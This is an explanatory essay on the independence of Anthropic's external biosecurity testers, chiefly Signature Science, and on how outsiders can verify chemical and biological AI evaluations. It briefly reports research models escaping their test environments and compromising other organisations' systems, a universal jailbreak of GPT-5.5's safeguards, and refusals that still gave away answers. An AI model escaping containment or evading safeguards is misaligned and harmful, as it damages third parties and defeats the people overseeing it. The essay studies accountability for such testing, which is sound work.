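Signature Science is one of Anthropic's external partners, organizations that build or run tests for a developer, usually under contract. It is hard to say in general whether such a partner is independent, because a paid tester may be free to publish whatever it finds, and an unpaid one may still depend on the developer for access to the model. It helps to ask separately who chooses and pays the tester, who decides what to test, who sees the full results and who publishes them.

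### What is known about Signature Science

Anthropic presumably chose and paid Signature Science, since the firm sells its AI services and says that both agencies and AI developers have turned to scientists for this kind of help. But neither company has published a fee, a contract or an explanation of Anthropic's choice. They may not have dealt with each other directly, because SecureBio or Deloitte could have hired Signature Science as a subcontractor. The size of the fee would be useful to know because a firm with around 90 employees could come to depend on one large client in a way that Deloitte would not.

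Anthropic seems to decide which risks to test for and which scores are worrying. In a 2025 job advertisement, it listed setting "thresholds of concern" among the duties of a biosecurity researcher, along with developing new tests with external partners. A partner could therefore still shape the tests. Signature Science's scientists may have decided which laboratory steps the virology tasks cover, or what counts as a correct protocol, but neither company has said who made these choices.

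It is also unclear how much of the results Signature Science has seen. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results from the Claude 4 system card as too sensitive to publish, but wrote that it shares its "complete assessment" with its external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners. A partner who has read that assessment can tell whether the public summary is fair. Signature Science may not be one of these partners, because it is credited only with helping to build a test, which is neither red teaming nor evaluating a model before release.

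Anthropic publishes the results, and Signature Science has issued no report of its own on the virology tasks or on any Claude model. Its contract may or may not allow one. A company that helped write a test but never ran it would have few results to report, so the lack of a report isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic has also reported other experts' findings itself. In March 2025 it described biodefence experts' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "mixed", without naming the experts. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had run most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside evaluators contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions, so they advise on decisions that Anthropic makes.

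### The case for hiring trusted experts

Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, a post from July 2023, gives the reasons for working this way. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of Anthropic's model. Few people have both the experience and the time that Anthropic argued this work requires: decades in their field, then 100 hours or more with a model to learn what it can do and how to get past its safeguards.

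The material is also dangerous, since a leak of the experts' notes could help an attacker. The experts used a version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public one, and they worked out which pieces of information someone would have to combine to cause harm. Anthropic therefore wanted trusted third parties and strong information security, and a company with a long record of government work on chemical and biological threats is an obvious candidate.

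This is a good reason to choose testers carefully and limit who sees the raw material, but a weaker reason to let only the developer report the findings, because an expert who can be trusted with dangerous details can also be trusted to leave them out of a public report.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Anthropic had hired to red-team its models, disclosed some test results in 2023, probably from the same project. That December, its executive chair told a US Senate forum what he could share publicly (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). His team had asked the models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions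 that imitated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse.

Casagrande's account was more specific than Anthropic's and somewhat more alarming. Anthropic had written that the risks might become real in two to three years, while Casagrande thought models able to truly aid misuse might be available the following year. Neither forecast was obviously better, but readers learned that an expert who had done the testing was more worried than the company that hired him.

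Anthropic did not consider contractors sufficient either. In the same post, it called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations as intermediaries between developers, governments and others with a stake in the results.

### What outsiders cannot check

In the 2026 *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because the results of tests on unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies that develop them. His example is the disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

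That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was the target of one of these attacks, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But the victim of a break-in may notice it, whereas if Anthropic miscalculated a virology score or left out an unfavourable run, nobody outside the company would have reason to suspect it. Holz's argument therefore applies even more strongly to the kind of test that Signature Science helped to build.

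The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their safety tests by late 2025. Anthropic did well in the comparison. The institute's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the partners behind each test, including Signature Science, and records that Anthropic disclosed its test set-up, thresholds and comparison scores. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help someone plan an attack with biological or chemical weapons, but did not describe its methods. The institute found no mention of biological or chemical tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

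The institute took its information on Claude from Anthropic's own system card and had no way to find out whether Anthropic's account was complete. This illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to verify these tests, though the institute does not itself argue that they are unable to.

### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what developers should disclose so that outsiders can judge their chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some of the co-authors work at SecureBio and METR, which test models for developers, so they know the practical obstacles but also have an interest in how demanding the standard is. They point to clinical medicine, which adopted reporting standards for its trials. They also cite cases where companies controlled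 the evidence about their own products, such as Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx, though they don't accuse AI developers of anything similar.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or completes tasks for a score. Both virology tasks fall under it, while red teaming and uplift studies do not. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

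- the threat that the test is meant to detect, including the scores that would rule it in or out and a sample question
- how the testers built and graded the test
- elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods used to get the best performance out of the model
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- how humans did on the same test, or another comparison if there are no human scores
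- how the developer reached its conclusions, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These spring 2025 reports were among the most detailed available. Two analysts judged most of the tests separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The team also invited the companies to object.

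For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No report met the remaining seven. These totals make the developers' reporting look better than it was in any single report, because they combine the best practice from all three. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any single test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.

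None of the reports contained a sample question or a full description of elicitation. None stated concretely what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests.

A result can look different depending on what the developer leaves out. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer, but when SecureBio tested both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder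 version of one of the six.

Reed and colleagues included the long-form virology tasks in their comparison but listed them only under SecureBio, omitting Deloitte and Signature Science. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic explains the threat behind these tasks and gives its thresholds and scores, but no sample subtask or human score. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether a trained virologist would get 0.5 or 0.95, so they can't judge how impressive Claude Opus 4's 0.83 is.

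All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. Their newer reports may be better, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### How much secrecy the danger justifies

Some of these omissions are reasonable because publishing the details could be dangerous. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to answer could help other people do the same.

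It can't be the whole explanation, though, because all three developers used versions of the same SecureBio test and left out different things. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a score is, but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Neither kind of information would help anyone grow a virus. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill many of the gaps by copying a few facts, such as the number of questions, from a test's original paper.

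Other possible reasons they suggest are that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable and that a published question can end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. The second reason applies far more to publishing a whole test than to publishing one example. Developers can also black out the sensitive parts of an example, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study.

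When details are too dangerous to publish in any form, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from it in the system card. Reed and colleagues would have accepted such a statement in place of the missing details. Anthropic already follows the first part of this recommendation by sharing its complete assessment with partners, but none of them has publicly stated whether the published summary matches what they saw.

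Signature Science could probably describe its part in the virology tasks briefly without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It would be less suited to judging whether the tasks are good tests, because it helped write them. The danger of the material does not explain why the fee, the contract terms and the company's right to publish remain unknown.

### Testers who publish their own findings

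A tester can publish its own assessment of a model, as SecureBio, the third partner in the virology tasks, did with GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off, and SecureBio ran its own tests.

The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also had three scientists with PhDs question the models for about 22 hours. They found that the models usually refused to give practical help with dangerous work, but some refusals contained the answer. In one test, a model declined to recommend a protein-design tool for a potentially harmful purpose, then named several correct ones for harmless use. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated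 planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

SecureBio also disclosed that it had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, and that on several tasks the model refused so often that the scores meant little. Anthropic avoids that problem in its own tests by using helpful-only models. SecureBio could publish freely enough to report awkward findings, but it had only eight days to test the model.

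SecureBio is not a complete outsider either. Its *AI and Biotechnology Risks* says that the organisation works with model developers on reducing risks, and its GPT-5.5 assessment does not appear to state whether OpenAI paid for the work or could ask for changes. Readers can still judge the assessment's scores and reasoning for themselves, which they can't do when a contractor's findings appear only in the developer's summary.

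A tester can also see confidential material and disagree with the developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR described how it had carried out the review and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

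The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted something similar for chemical and biological risks. They suggested that, at a minimum, an assessor should get all the non-public data behind Anthropic's decision and answers to follow-up questions, and then publish its own conclusions. They pointed to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example to follow.

### Government testing, and working for both sides

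Government testers need developers' cooperation even though they don't need their money. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute was unable to verify the final version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Testing by CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, is also voluntary for developers.

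Governments don't necessarily publish more, either. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. According to Anthropic, the agency gives it only high-level results and guidance to protect nuclear secrets, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore know less about these tests than about the virology tasks. Governments can publish results in other fields, though. In December 2024, NIST published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that was done before the model's release.

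CAISI also relies on some of the same outside experts as developers. Signature Science has worked on tests for Anthropic and has an agreement that lets CAISI order tests from it. This overlap could add a check, because people who have built a developer's tests know what those tests leave out and can help the government write better ones. Government orders would also make the company less dependent on developers for income.

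The same overlap could create a conflict of interest. A company that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason not to design a government test that the developer's model would do badly on. Reused questions are a more practical worry, because Signature Science also offers developers questions for training. If CAISI tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests with questions similar to those it was trained on, the model could look safer than it is.

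There is no evidence that any of this has happened. Federal agencies often hire companies that also work for the industries the agencies oversee, and can require those companies to keep staff and data separate. CAISI may have required this, but Signature Science mentions no such rules in its announcement of the agreement. Barring every firm that has worked for a developer would exclude at least three of the agreement's five recipients, and CAISI might struggle to replace them in such a small field. It would be more practical for testers to tell CAISI which developers they work for, and never to sell it questions a developer has already seen.

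### What the changes of 2026 would alter

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (September 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports but has not done so.

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In April 2026, when the requirement was still a bill, Transformer described it as a way to verify that companies comply with their own safety policies. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had run the tests it promised and reported them accurately. That would largely answer Holz, but it would not necessarily show whether the virology tasks are good tests. California's registry of auditors should make it easier to see who does such work, and would be more useful if auditors had to list the developers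 that pay them.

The developers' own pledges could take effect sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see failed runs and internal disagreements that never appear in a system card. The pledges are voluntary and would do little for the public if the evaluators needed the company's permission to publish.

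Signature Science would be a poor choice to audit the virology tasks, since it would be evaluating its own work. Its scientists could still help whoever does audit them, because they should know which parts of the real work the tasks leave out.
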